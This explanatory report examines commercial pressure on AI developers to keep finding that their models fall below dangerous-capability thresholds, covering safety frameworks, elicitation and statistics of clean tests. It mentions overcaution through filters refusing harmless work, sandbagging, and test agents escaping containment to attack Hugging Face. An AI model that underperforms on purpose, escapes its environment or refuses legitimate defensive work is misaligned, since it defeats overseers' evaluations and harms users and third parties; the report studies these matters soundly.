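# Commercial pressure on AI developers to keep concluding that their models lack dangerous capabilities

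## Capability thresholds and the claim that a model falls below them

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies that build the most advanced AI models test them for abilities that could help someone cause harm on a very large scale. The main worries are biological and chemical weapons, attacks on computer systems, and AI research that runs without people. When a company concludes that a model has such an ability, its own policy calls for stronger safeguards, which bring cost, delay and limits on who may use the model. When it concludes that the model lacks the ability, it can sell the model with fewer restrictions. Each company judges its own models, so it has a commercial reason to keep concluding that they lack these abilities, even after the evidence for that conclusion has weakened. Outsiders can't easily establish whether this incentive has affected companies' conclusions,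 because most of the testing happens inside the companies.

### How a safety framework works

A developer's safety framework is a published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do about them. The framework describes capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards become necessary. The developer tests a model, decides whether it has crossed a threshold, and applies the corresponding safeguards. It usually publishes the tests and its reasoning in a system card, a report released with the model (some companies call it a model card). A developer concedes a threshold when it states that a model has crossed it or that it can no longer rule this out.

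OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. It addresses capabilities that could lead to "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Each field has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes High capability as something that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability as something that could open new ones.

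In cybersecurity, a model counts as High if it removes the bottlenecks that now limit how many attacks people can mount, for example by carrying out whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automatically finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* gives the more concrete examples of a model that builds working "zero-day" exploits (attacks on flaws the software's maker does not yet know about) against well-defended systems, and one that gives real help with stealthy intrusions into companies and industrial plants. A model counts as Critical if, with tools but without human help, it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many hardened, critical systems, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a goal.

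OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before it releases a model rated High to outsiders, and tighter security during its development. For a model rated Critical, it requires safeguards during development too, whether or not it plans a release. In the 2025 text, it committed to halting further development until it had worked out what those safeguards should be. The definitions of High and Critical contain no test scores, and phrases such as "reasonably hardened" leave a good deal to judgement.

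Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, dates from September 2023 and introduced AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. An ASL is a package of protections, not a grade for the model. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, Anthropic originally defined levels of capability, attached protections to each, and committed itself to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened with a promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. The ASL-3 package includes classifiers (programs that screen prompts and answers), controls on which trusted users are exempt from them, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the safeguards, and security measures against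 theft of the model.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and no longer organises it by ASL, though the ASL-3 protections remain in force. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a table of four thresholds:

- A model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make known types of chemical or biological weapon.
- A model could stand in for the scarce experts whose skill now limits the development of new ones.
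- AI systems have so much access and independence that they could plausibly carry out sabotage with catastrophic results.
- AI systems could fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large research teams, above all in AI itself.

For each threshold, Anthropic's table lists the company's own plans and what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally. The table has no row for cyberattacks, but Anthropic still restricts that capability. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), it sells one underlying model under two names. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos.

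OpenAI and Anthropic each write their own thresholds, run the tests (with some help from outside testers) and judge the results. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. At Anthropic, staff experts draft a risk report, and the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision.

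Anthropic also works with outside reviewers, but its policy requires a full outside review in only two situations. The first is when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, requests one. The second is when a report withholds important information from the public and covers a model that Anthropic itself has found to cross its threshold for automated AI research. If Anthropic finds that a model has not crossed that threshold, the second requirement does not apply. Anthropic acknowledges in the same policy that third parties would probably be the best judges of whether a developer's safety arguments are adequate.

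### The inability argument

A developer that releases a model because it falls below a threshold is making an inability argument, which is that the model is safe to deploy because it cannot cause the harm in question. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes such a system as one that could not cause serious harm "even if it attempts to". For years, developers relied mainly on this argument. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that its models' limitations had until then given it confidence that they were safe to deploy.

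Developers seldom spell out the argument that a model falls below a capability threshold. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), by researchers at GovAI and the UK government's AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute), does so for cyberattacks. It uses the safety case, a format from industries such as nuclear power and aviation in which engineers give a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. The paper separates inability, the claim that a model lacks the capability to cause the harm, from two other grounds for confidence. A developer may argue "control", meaning that the safeguards around a model prevent the harm, or "trustworthiness", meaning that the model could do harm but will reliably behave well. Inability is the simplest of these claims because it is supposed to hold even with every safeguard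 removed.

Their template starts from a threat model, which names an attacker, a method and a target. In one example, a person with technical training but no hacking expertise uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The worry is that the model lifts this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice". Such an improvement over what the person could do with other available help is called uplift. The developer needs to examine only the easiest scenarios, on the reasoning that a model too weak for these is very probably too weak for harder ones.

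The developer can't test this by attacking a real power grid, so it picks proxy tasks. In cybersecurity these are mostly "capture-the-flag" exercises, where the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The developer has to justify its choice of tasks with expert opinion or with experiments that show how people of known skill perform on them. It then tests the model, either alone or with a human supervising, or runs an uplift experiment, which measures how well people do with the model's help.

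During the test, testers try to get the model to show its full ability, which is called elicitation, because a poor score from a badly equipped model would be little evidence that it lacks a capability. Testers try different prompts, allow repeated attempts, and sometimes train the model further for the task. They also build a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated steps. Goemans and colleagues ask the developer for evidence that it followed best practice in this work.

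Suppose the model does no better than the apprentice on a set of proxy tasks about discovering flaws. The developer infers that the model lacks the skill those tasks stand for, and therefore cannot raise a non-expert to apprentice level. If the same holds for the other scenarios, the developer concludes that the model poses no unacceptable risk from known kinds of cyberattack. This reasoning does not work for new kinds of attack, because nobody can list them beforehand, so the template relies on monitoring after release and a commitment to revise the case.

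Each link depends on an assumption that could be false: that the scenarios cover the important dangers, that the exercises resemble real attacks, that the testers tried hard enough. Goemans and colleagues call the possible failures "defeaters" and want developers to write them down. They also defend stating thresholds in words. They argue that nobody could reliably evaluate a numerical risk threshold for these models, and that attaching one to test scores would suggest a rigour that does not exist.

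### What a failed test shows

Developers use rule-out tests to show that a model lacks a dangerous capability, and they can draw that conclusion only if the model fails. A low score is therefore convenient for the developer, whereas on an ordinary benchmark the developer wants a high score and will work to get one.

It is also easier to show that a model has a capability than that it lacks one. If a model breaks into the test system, the testers know that it can, but if it fails, they know only that it failed with those prompts, those tools and that number of attempts. When a model succeeds at a task in only 5 percent of attempts, a tester who tries once has a 95 percent chance of seeing it fail. An attacker who tries 50 times has about a 92 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95⁵⁰, if the attempts are independent). The attacker may also have a better scaffold or know more about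 hacking than the tester.

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed the first year of its policy and found that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, according to its history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026). The missing techniques included prompting the model to reason step by step and "best-of-N", which means taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic thought the risk that it had substantially underestimated its models was low.

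A model could score below its true ability because testers elicited it poorly or because it underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI proposes either to find an elicitation method that overcomes sandbagging or to assume a conservative upper bound on the model's true ability. The AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* treats arguments that a model lacks a capability as good ones when the model's ability is low enough. The institute says confidence in these arguments should fall as results approach a threshold.

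One way to deal with the doubt is to stop requiring proof that a model is dangerous. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 scored 27 percent on a capture-the-flag exercise in August 2025, and that a later model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, scored 76 percent that November. It then said it would plan as though each new model could reach High, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). In August 2026, while still testing its coming model Astra, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" Critical ability, the level above High, in that model.

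### Four ways to be wrong about a threshold

Suppose a developer publishes a system card with the sentence "this model does not meet our biological weapons threshold", and a year later it becomes clear that the model did. The sentence may have been a lie, but there are at least three other ways the developer could have come to publish it.

A published claim that a model falls below a capability threshold is a deliberate false statement if the people responsible for it believed the model had crossed the threshold. Showing this requires evidence of what they believed at the time, such as internal messages or an earlier draft.

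A motivated conclusion is harder to catch than a deliberate lie. The people responsible believed what they published, but they reached it by a process that favoured the answer they preferred. They may have looked for faults in the test after a high score but not after a low one, or asked for a further experiment each time the existing ones gave an unwelcome result. Each decision may be defensible on its own, so the sign to look for is doubts being resolved in the same direction across many decisions.

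A model can also score too low because the testers made too little effort, for example if they had only ten days and used a plain prompt. The score would then be too low whatever anyone hoped to find. Anthropic's missing elicitation techniques seem to be a case of this, judging by the company's own account. But insufficient effort is hard to separate from motivated conclusions, because management decides how much time and money testing gets and may see little reason to pay for a more thorough search when a cheap one has produced a welcome result.

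Finally, the developer may have looked equally hard for evidence on both sides and made an honest judgement under uncertainty that turned out to be wrong. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold then in force for AI research. It added that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". A developer judging a close case honestly would write this, but a preference for one answer can also sway such subjective assessments without anyone noticing. Anthropic's candour about the difficulty does not show whether that happened.

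### Which thresholds developers have conceded

By late 2026 the leading developers no longer claim that their models fall below every capability threshold. OpenAI gave its ChatGPT Agent a High rating for biology in July 2025, and InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reported the first Critical rating in September 2026. The two models OpenAI released in November, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, are both rated Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry, and Astra is also rated High for AI self-improvement, as EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). When OpenAI rates a model High for self-improvement, it is also judging that the model falls short of Critical, the level at which AI research becomes fully automated.

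In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known chemical or biological weapon. But it also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new one.

Anthropic will consider its threshold for AI research met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects AI progress at double the normal pace, plausibly in large part because of automation. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two documents that Anthropic issued a day apart in November. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic did not consider that model to have met the threshold and said it did not seem close to replacing the research staff, but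 called the assessment uncertain. In a filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic declared the threshold met, based on its overall pace and the models it expects to build next. It now concedes a doubling of the pace but still denies full automation. The two statements are compatible because the filing concerns the company's trajectory and the card concerns a single model.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had already examined Anthropic's earlier denial, with access to unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had crossed the threshold by then. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not.

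## What a developer loses and gains by admitting a dangerous capability

A developer that concedes its model has reached a dangerous-capability threshold may have to delay a release, pause training and tighten its security. It then pays to filter users' requests and the model's answers, turns away some legitimate customers, and deals with officials who want a say in who may use the model. In return it may win publicity, customers and goodwill. Developers have published figures for a few of the losses and hardly any of the gains, so any comparison is rough.

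### The Astra case

OpenAI's handling of Astra in the summer of 2026 is the best-documented example. It began in July, when other OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for people to download. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company then paused some of its most advanced training, including part of Astra's, for two weeks while it isolated its systems better and expanded its monitoring.

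On 7 August, after several days of testing, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. It had rated no earlier model above High in cybersecurity. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and stronger protection for the model's files. It also put automated monitors on every use of Astra as an agent, even during training, so that security staff could interrupt risky behaviour. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* suggested that OpenAI might be the first leading developer to commit to slowing one of its own models over cyber risk.

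On 1 September OpenAI replaced "cannot rule out" with a definite Critical rating. Astra had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. Astra did far better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two zero-days, or previously unknown flaws. In assessments led by human experts, it built an attack that ran commands on a computer as soon as the browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of a hardened operating system.

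In the same announcement, OpenAI judged its new safeguards good enough for release, and it released Astra two days later. Customers in its Daybreak programme got access before ordinary paying users, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Only a small group of "alpha testers" got the strongest cyber functions. Forlini's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (2026) reported that the group included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure.

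OpenAI warned everyone else that the safeguards would sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity. Long-running tasks unrelated to security could also trigger them. ChatGPT may ask a user to review an action that the monitor has paused, but a task sent through OpenAI's API stops. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* noted that the lost work would include efforts by agencies and businesses to fix their own vulnerabilities to AI-assisted attacks.

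The release came 27 days after the first announcement, but that gap doesn't show exactly how long the concession delayed it. An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that the launch had slipped by some weeks because of the pause after the Hugging Face attack and the extra time spent on safety. OpenAI ties the two-week training pause to the attack, so it might have happened regardless of Astra's rating. The company also held back larger runs of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for future versions of Astra. It restarted the main run on 28 August, once it had stricter requirements for the training environment.

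The timing also limits what we can learn from Astra about the incentive to deny dangerous capabilities. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*, pointed out that OpenAI's test agents had escaped at least three times in the preceding three weeks, though with safeguards deliberately lowered. After that, few people would have believed OpenAI if it had said its next, stronger model was well short of Critical. A developer with no recent scandal would find that easier to say.

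*OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* (Hale, 2026) reported on 29 September that GPT-6.1, the successor to the delayed Astra, would probably be late as well.

### Claude Opus 4 and safeguards without a verdict

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 protections, though it said it had not yet determined whether the model needed them. Its policy at the time called for the protections if a model had reached the capability threshold or if Anthropic had not yet established that the model was far enough below that threshold. Anthropic wrote in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it had judged its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, not to need the protections, but had begun preparing them because it expected that a coming model might.

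Much of the expense was for securing the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without its safeguards. Anthropic put in place more than 100 security controls. For example, two people must approve any access to the weights, and staff computers run only approved software. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. The files are so large that copying them out at the limited speed would take a long time, which gives the security team time to notice. To set those limits, Anthropic had to work out how data moved inside the company.

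Anthropic had prepared early, so it released the model and its protections together. OpenAI had to stop work on Astra because some of that work did not meet the security level required after the test results. Anthropic had a somewhat easier task, though, since ASL-3 was less demanding. The ASL-3 filters covered only extended help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while OpenAI also had to guard against Astra itself taking harmful actions during development.

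A developer that adopts safeguards early also saves little by insisting that its model is below the threshold, because it has already paid for the protections and launched with them. Anthropic still had some reason to insist on this for Opus 4, because it said it might remove or adjust the protections if further testing showed that the model had not crossed the threshold.

### Filters and refusals

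The safeguards that users notice most are classifiers, which use computing power on every exchange and block some harmless requests. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version added 23.7 percent to the computing power needed to run the model and refused an extra 0.38 percent of a sample of 5,000 real conversations.

Those numbers are now out of date. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage system. First, a detector called a probe reads the model's internal activity as it writes. This adds almost no computation because the probe reuses what the model has already computed. The probe flagged about 5.5 percent of traffic as suspicious. For that traffic, a separate classifier that needs more computation examines the whole exchange, and the system uses both scores to determine whether to block it.

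This system needs 3.5 percent of the extra computing that the previous generation needed. If that generation added roughly the 23.7 percent measured in 2025, the new filters add less than 1 percent to the computing needed to run a model. Cunningham and colleagues ran the filters for a month on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the filters flagged 0.05 percent of queries for refusal. The paper reports a refusal rate of 0.073 percent for the immediate predecessor, so the improvement over that system was smaller than the improvement over 2025. The reduction in computing did not weaken the filters, since people paid to break them found about 5 serious vulnerabilities per million attempts, compared with 19 per million for the older system.

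Running filters for weapons alone, then, has become a small burden. But those figures don't describe the safeguards on Anthropic's strongest models, which also cover cybersecurity and much of biology. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said it had tuned the safeguards conservatively to release the model safely and quickly, and that they triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. A session contains many exchanges, so this rate can't be compared directly with 0.05 percent of queries, but users could still encounter the safeguards fairly often. When the safeguards triggered, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead.

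Anthropic narrowed the filters after customers complained. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported in August that an update had cut switches to the weaker model on biology questions by about 85 percent. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* said programmers would see about 60 percent fewer interruptions per session from the cyber safeguards. Part of that reduction came from letting Fable 5.1 search for software flaws, which the earlier safeguards had blocked, although it still may not write the code to exploit them. Anthropic still expected its classifiers to block some harmless uses and to trigger more often than those on its less capable Opus 5.

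The safeguards also affect benchmark scores. On the programming test Terminal-Bench 4.0, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 percent and Fable 5.1, the same model with tighter restrictions, scored 55.8 percent. Anthropic ran Fable with its safeguards on and let an older model finish the tasks they interrupted, which probably explains at least part of the gap. A five-point gap matters commercially because customers compare these scores.

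A developer can lose a customer altogether, as happened with Hugging Face. Forlini reports that the company turned to Anthropic's models for help while fighting off the attack by OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models refused, and Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model instead. Such refusals send defenders to a competitor without stopping attackers, who could use the same open model.

Monitoring for misuse also uses compute and can put off customers. OpenAI monitors Astra for unauthorised actions whenever an outside customer has it use tools, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says comes "with significant compute cost". Anthropic at first required business customers to let it keep their data so that it could detect new kinds of attack and repeated attempts at misuse. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* gives the period as 30 days. Many companies object to such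 storage, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, lists the rule among several reasons why Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026, alongside unpopular models and the arrival of Astra. It is unclear how much of the slowdown the rule caused, but Anthropic worked with more than 100 customers on a replacement that leaves the data on the customer's own systems.

### Restricted access and government attention

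Instead of filtering out a dangerous ability, a developer can sell it only to customers it has vetted, but this leaves it with a smaller market. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, recounts that Anthropic had provided Claude Mythos Preview only to a strictly limited group since April 2026. The Decoder reported that its successor, Mythos 5, would also be limited to cyber defenders at first, and that Anthropic would widen access in coordination with the US government. In September, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations, and Anthropic was still working with the government to admit more domestic and foreign ones.

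Some investors dislike that dependence on officials. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (June 2026) found investors and executives asking for rules instead of case-by-case decisions about who may use a model. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, complained that it is "hard to build when there's a moving target". By August the administration had briefed companies on a voluntary process for reviewing models before release, but the companies still did not know how long a review would take. OpenAI told the White House about the Astra delay without being asked, according to an official there.

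Officials would probably take an interest in a model like Astra even if its developer denied that it had crossed a dangerous capability threshold, so the admission causes only part of this burden. But a public admission gives officials a reason to act immediately and identifies which model to ask about.

### What a developer can gain

A developer that says its model is dangerously good at hacking is also saying that the model is very good at programming. OpenAI published Astra's perfect ExploitBench score in the same post that announced the Critical rating. Anthropic's Mythos was in the headlines for months before most people could use it. Critics have noticed this pattern. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* set the companies' June 2026 warnings beside their new products and plans to sell shares to the public.

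The companies can also sell the dangerous capability to defenders. Forlini reports that OpenAI regards defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue and a main priority for its new chief revenue officer. Anthropic uses Mythos 5.1 in Claude Security, which searches a customer's code for flaws and suggests repairs. Neither company has much to sell defenders unless it can tell them that its model finds flaws others miss.

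Goodwill with governments is harder to establish. The US government was among Astra's first testers, and it helped Anthropic set up the programme that gives life scientists access to Mythos 5.1. Such relationships help companies that need official cooperation to expand access, but a reputation for caution doesn't guarantee them. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) describes how the Defense Department cut its use of Claude and labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused a demand on safety grounds. OpenAI announced its own deal with the department hours later. The dispute was about military use of a model, not a capability threshold, but it shows that officials may also punish restraint.

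Admitting a dangerous capability may help a company keep its staff. OpenAI lost several senior safety people in 2026, including its head of safety systems. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that even more of its researchers would leave without the pause (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). This is one person's opinion, but it is plausible because such researchers are scarce and can easily find work at a rival.

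A more cynical account holds that warnings help the largest companies fend off cheaper competitors. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, observes that the big American developers are issuing warnings just as Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, erode their commercial advantage. A law that required filters and vetted access would suit OpenAI and Anthropic, which run their models on servers they control. The maker of an open-weight model can't filter or withdraw it once people have copies. The large companies therefore have an interest in such laws, whether or not it motivates them.

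That account explains general warnings better than it explains a Critical rating. A rating puts immediate obligations on the company that issues it and none on its rivals, while a general warning carries no such obligations. Anthropic told investors in the filing for its share sale that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). A company can give that warning and still conclude that each of its current models falls below the relevant threshold.

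In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst meanwhile advised investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could ever slow releases or limit how Anthropic makes money from its most capable models. Companies preparing to sell shares have to reassure both investors and the government. OpenAI and Anthropic took opposite approaches on one day in September 2026, when OpenAI announced the Critical rating and its restrictions while Anthropic advertised lower prices and fewer interruptions, as Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) recounts.

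### Where the gains can cover the costs

In cybersecurity, the gains come closest to offsetting the losses. A bank that wants to repair its software needs a model that can find the flaws, and a developer can charge for that ability while keeping it from the general public. OpenAI conceded a Critical rating in September and released two more models with the same rating in November, so the burden was evidently bearable. The first concession is probably the most burdensome, because later models can reuse much of the security and many of the filters.

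A developer gains less by admitting a dangerous capability in biology, because no legitimate customer wants help with a chemical or biological weapon. The customers it risks losing are scientists whose ordinary research resembles weapons work. Narrow filters barely affect them, so a developer loses fairly little business by admitting that a model has reached the lower biology threshold. It could lose more at a higher threshold if the safeguards had to cover more of ordinary research. Anthropic concluded in September that Mythos 5.1 fell short of its next biology threshold, and for that reason released it with the same safeguards as Mythos 5. If it had concluded otherwise, it might have had to restrict the life-science work it was trying to open up. This gives Anthropic a motive to find that the model fell short, but it isn't evidence that the conclusion was wrong.

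Whether a developer gains or loses by admitting that its models can automate AI research depends on what it has promised to do in that case. The main user of this ability is the developer itself. Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the industry, reads Anthropic's filing as saying that its core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it will lose to rivals if it fails. If a Critical rating for self-improvement triggered the halt in OpenAI's 2025 framework, extra sales could not easily make up for it. But if the admission does not stop the work, investors may take it as good news, because it means the company is speeding up its own research. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its earlier promise to pause, and it declared its AI research threshold met in a filing for investors.

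A developer can feel pressure not to admit a dangerous capability even if the losses don't always exceed the gains. The losses affect the next product launch, while the gains in trust may come years later or go to the industry as a whole. This helps explain why the pressure is strongest near a threshold.

### Models that stay inside the company

A developer can avoid some of the losses by using a model only internally. It gives up the revenue from selling the model, but it has no customers to turn away and needs no access programme. Anthropic did this with Model 2, which it had no plans to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's staff used the model heavily for programming, agentic work and generating data. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it never intends to sell, so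 Model 2 is not evidence that the company was avoiding safeguards.

By November, staff were openly disputing internal-only use. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates at the two companies. They told Mills that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely, and that these models were far more powerful than the public ones and had proved difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some employees thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. A third proposal was to keep future frontier models internal and sell access only through particular products, such as those for science and mathematics.

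Mills's sources are anonymous, and "many employees" is imprecise. They also worried mainly about control, whereas capability thresholds concern what a model can do. Still, the account suggests that not everyone inside these companies prefers to believe that the models are harmless. The staff who spoke to Mills feared that executives would put profit before safety. Marks, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, similarly said in September that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors, and that the most senior employees are the most worried (Fortune, 2026).

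OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. Even if a developer keeps a model internal, thieves can steal the weights, and the model can break into another company's systems during testing, as OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face. This is why OpenAI's rules for Critical models apply during development.

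A developer that uses a model only internally can still get some of the publicity of a release. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years, and the result advertised the company's research without giving customers access to the model. Outsiders lose the system card that normally comes with a release. Anthropic did discuss Model 2 in its August risk report, where it admitted that it was less confident in its assessment than in earlier reports because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models.

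## Why the pressure is strongest near a threshold

A developer bears most of the cost of conceding that its model has crossed a threshold, while most of the harm from wrongly denying a dangerous capability would fall on other people. The developer and the public would still want the same decision about a model that is plainly weak or plainly dangerous, so this difference matters little in those cases. They disagree about models near the threshold, where the tests also give the least certain answers.

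### A model of the decision

Suppose a developer has tested a model and still isn't sure whether the model has crossed a capability threshold. Let p be the probability that it has. If the developer concedes that it has, the developer loses C through delay, spending on safeguards and lost customers. If the developer denies it and is right, it loses nothing. If the developer denies it and is wrong, it loses L, perhaps through lawsuits and lost trust, and everyone else loses S. For simplicity, assume that conceding leads to safeguards that prevent L and S completely.

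The developer loses pL on average by denying, so denial is its better choice while p is below C/L. When losses to others, S, are included, the average loss rises to p(L + S), and denial is better for society only while p is below C/(L + S).

If C = 0.5, L = 2 and S = 18 (invented figures, in billions of dollars), the developer's cut-off is 0.5/2, or 25 percent, and society's is 0.5/(2 + 18), or 2.5 percent.

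| Probability that the model is over the threshold | Developer's expected loss from denying | Everyone's expected loss from denying | Cost of conceding | Who prefers what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.5 | Both prefer denial |
| 10% | 0.2 | 2 | 0.5 | Developer prefers denial, society prefers concession |
| 40% | 0.8 | 8 | 0.5 | Both prefer concession |

The developer's interests conflict with those of society as a whole only when the probability is between 2.5 and 25 percent. At 10 percent, denying the capability saves the developer an expected $300 million but leaves society an expected $1.5 billion worse off.

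A developer that has promised to concede whenever it can't rule out a capability has publicly accepted something like society's cut-off. In the disputed range, it loses money by keeping that promise, and it can avoid the loss by judging p to be lower than it is. A slightly generous reading of one test may be enough if p is 4 percent, but at 60 percent the developer would have to explain away a great deal of evidence, and on these figures doing so would be against its own interest.

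The disputed range shrinks if safeguards become cheaper. If C were a tenth as large, the cut-offs would fall to 2.5 and 0.25 percent. The range also shrinks if the developer has to pay for more of the harm, and disappears if the developer has to pay for all of it.

By contrast, a rival that does not concede raises C, because customers who dislike filters and delays can switch to it. If C doubles to $1 billion, the developer prefers denial until the probability that the model is dangerous reaches 50 percent. If C passes $2 billion, the developer prefers denial even when it is certain of the danger. Society's cut-off moves much less, because the sales that one company loses go to the other.

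The rival also gives the developer a more respectable reason not to concede. If attackers can use the rival's model instead, safeguards on one model prevent less harm. If they prevented only half as much, both original cut-offs would double, to 50 and 5 percent. Each company can make this argument about the other's model.

No developer knows these quantities with any precision, and people within a company weigh them differently. An executive whose success depends on the next launch may give C its full weight and largely ignore a loss that might come in three years. Some staff may care a great deal about S.

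### What a clean set of tests can show

The decision depends on p, which the developer has to estimate partly from tests that the model has failed. A model that fails all of n independent trials could still have a true success rate above zero. Statisticians usually give a 95 percent upper bound, which is the rate r at which n failures in a row would happen only 5 percent of the time. Solving (1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05 gives about 3 percent for 100 trials and 26 percent for 10, so ten failures in a row are compatible with a model that succeeds one time in four. For larger n, the bound is roughly 3/n. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

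The same reasoning applies to whole tests. Suppose each test has a 30 percent chance of revealing a capability that the model has. Two independent tests will reveal it 51 percent of the time, and five will reveal it 83 percent of the time (1 − 0.7⁵). If the developer initially thinks the model is equally likely to be above or below the threshold, and the tests never give false alarms, the probability that the model is above it is still 33 percent after two clean tests and 14 percent after five. With the invented costs above, the developer could stop after four clean tests, report every result truthfully, and be content to deny the capability, but society would want eleven.

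The strength of the evidence from a clean result also depends on how rare the behaviour is. Kaur studies tests for harmful outputs, but the same arithmetic applies to capabilities. A model that produces harm in 1 percent of trials has only a 0.5 percent chance of producing none in 520 trials, so a clean result is strong evidence against a rate that high. A model with a rate of 0.01 percent would pass the same test 95 percent of the time.

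Kaur also works out how much testing a given attitude to risk requires. A regulator who thinks an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and who starts from even odds, needs 915 clean trials to distinguish a 1 percent rate of harm from a 0.5 percent rate. Distinguishing a 0.01 percent rate from one half as high takes 92,097 trials.

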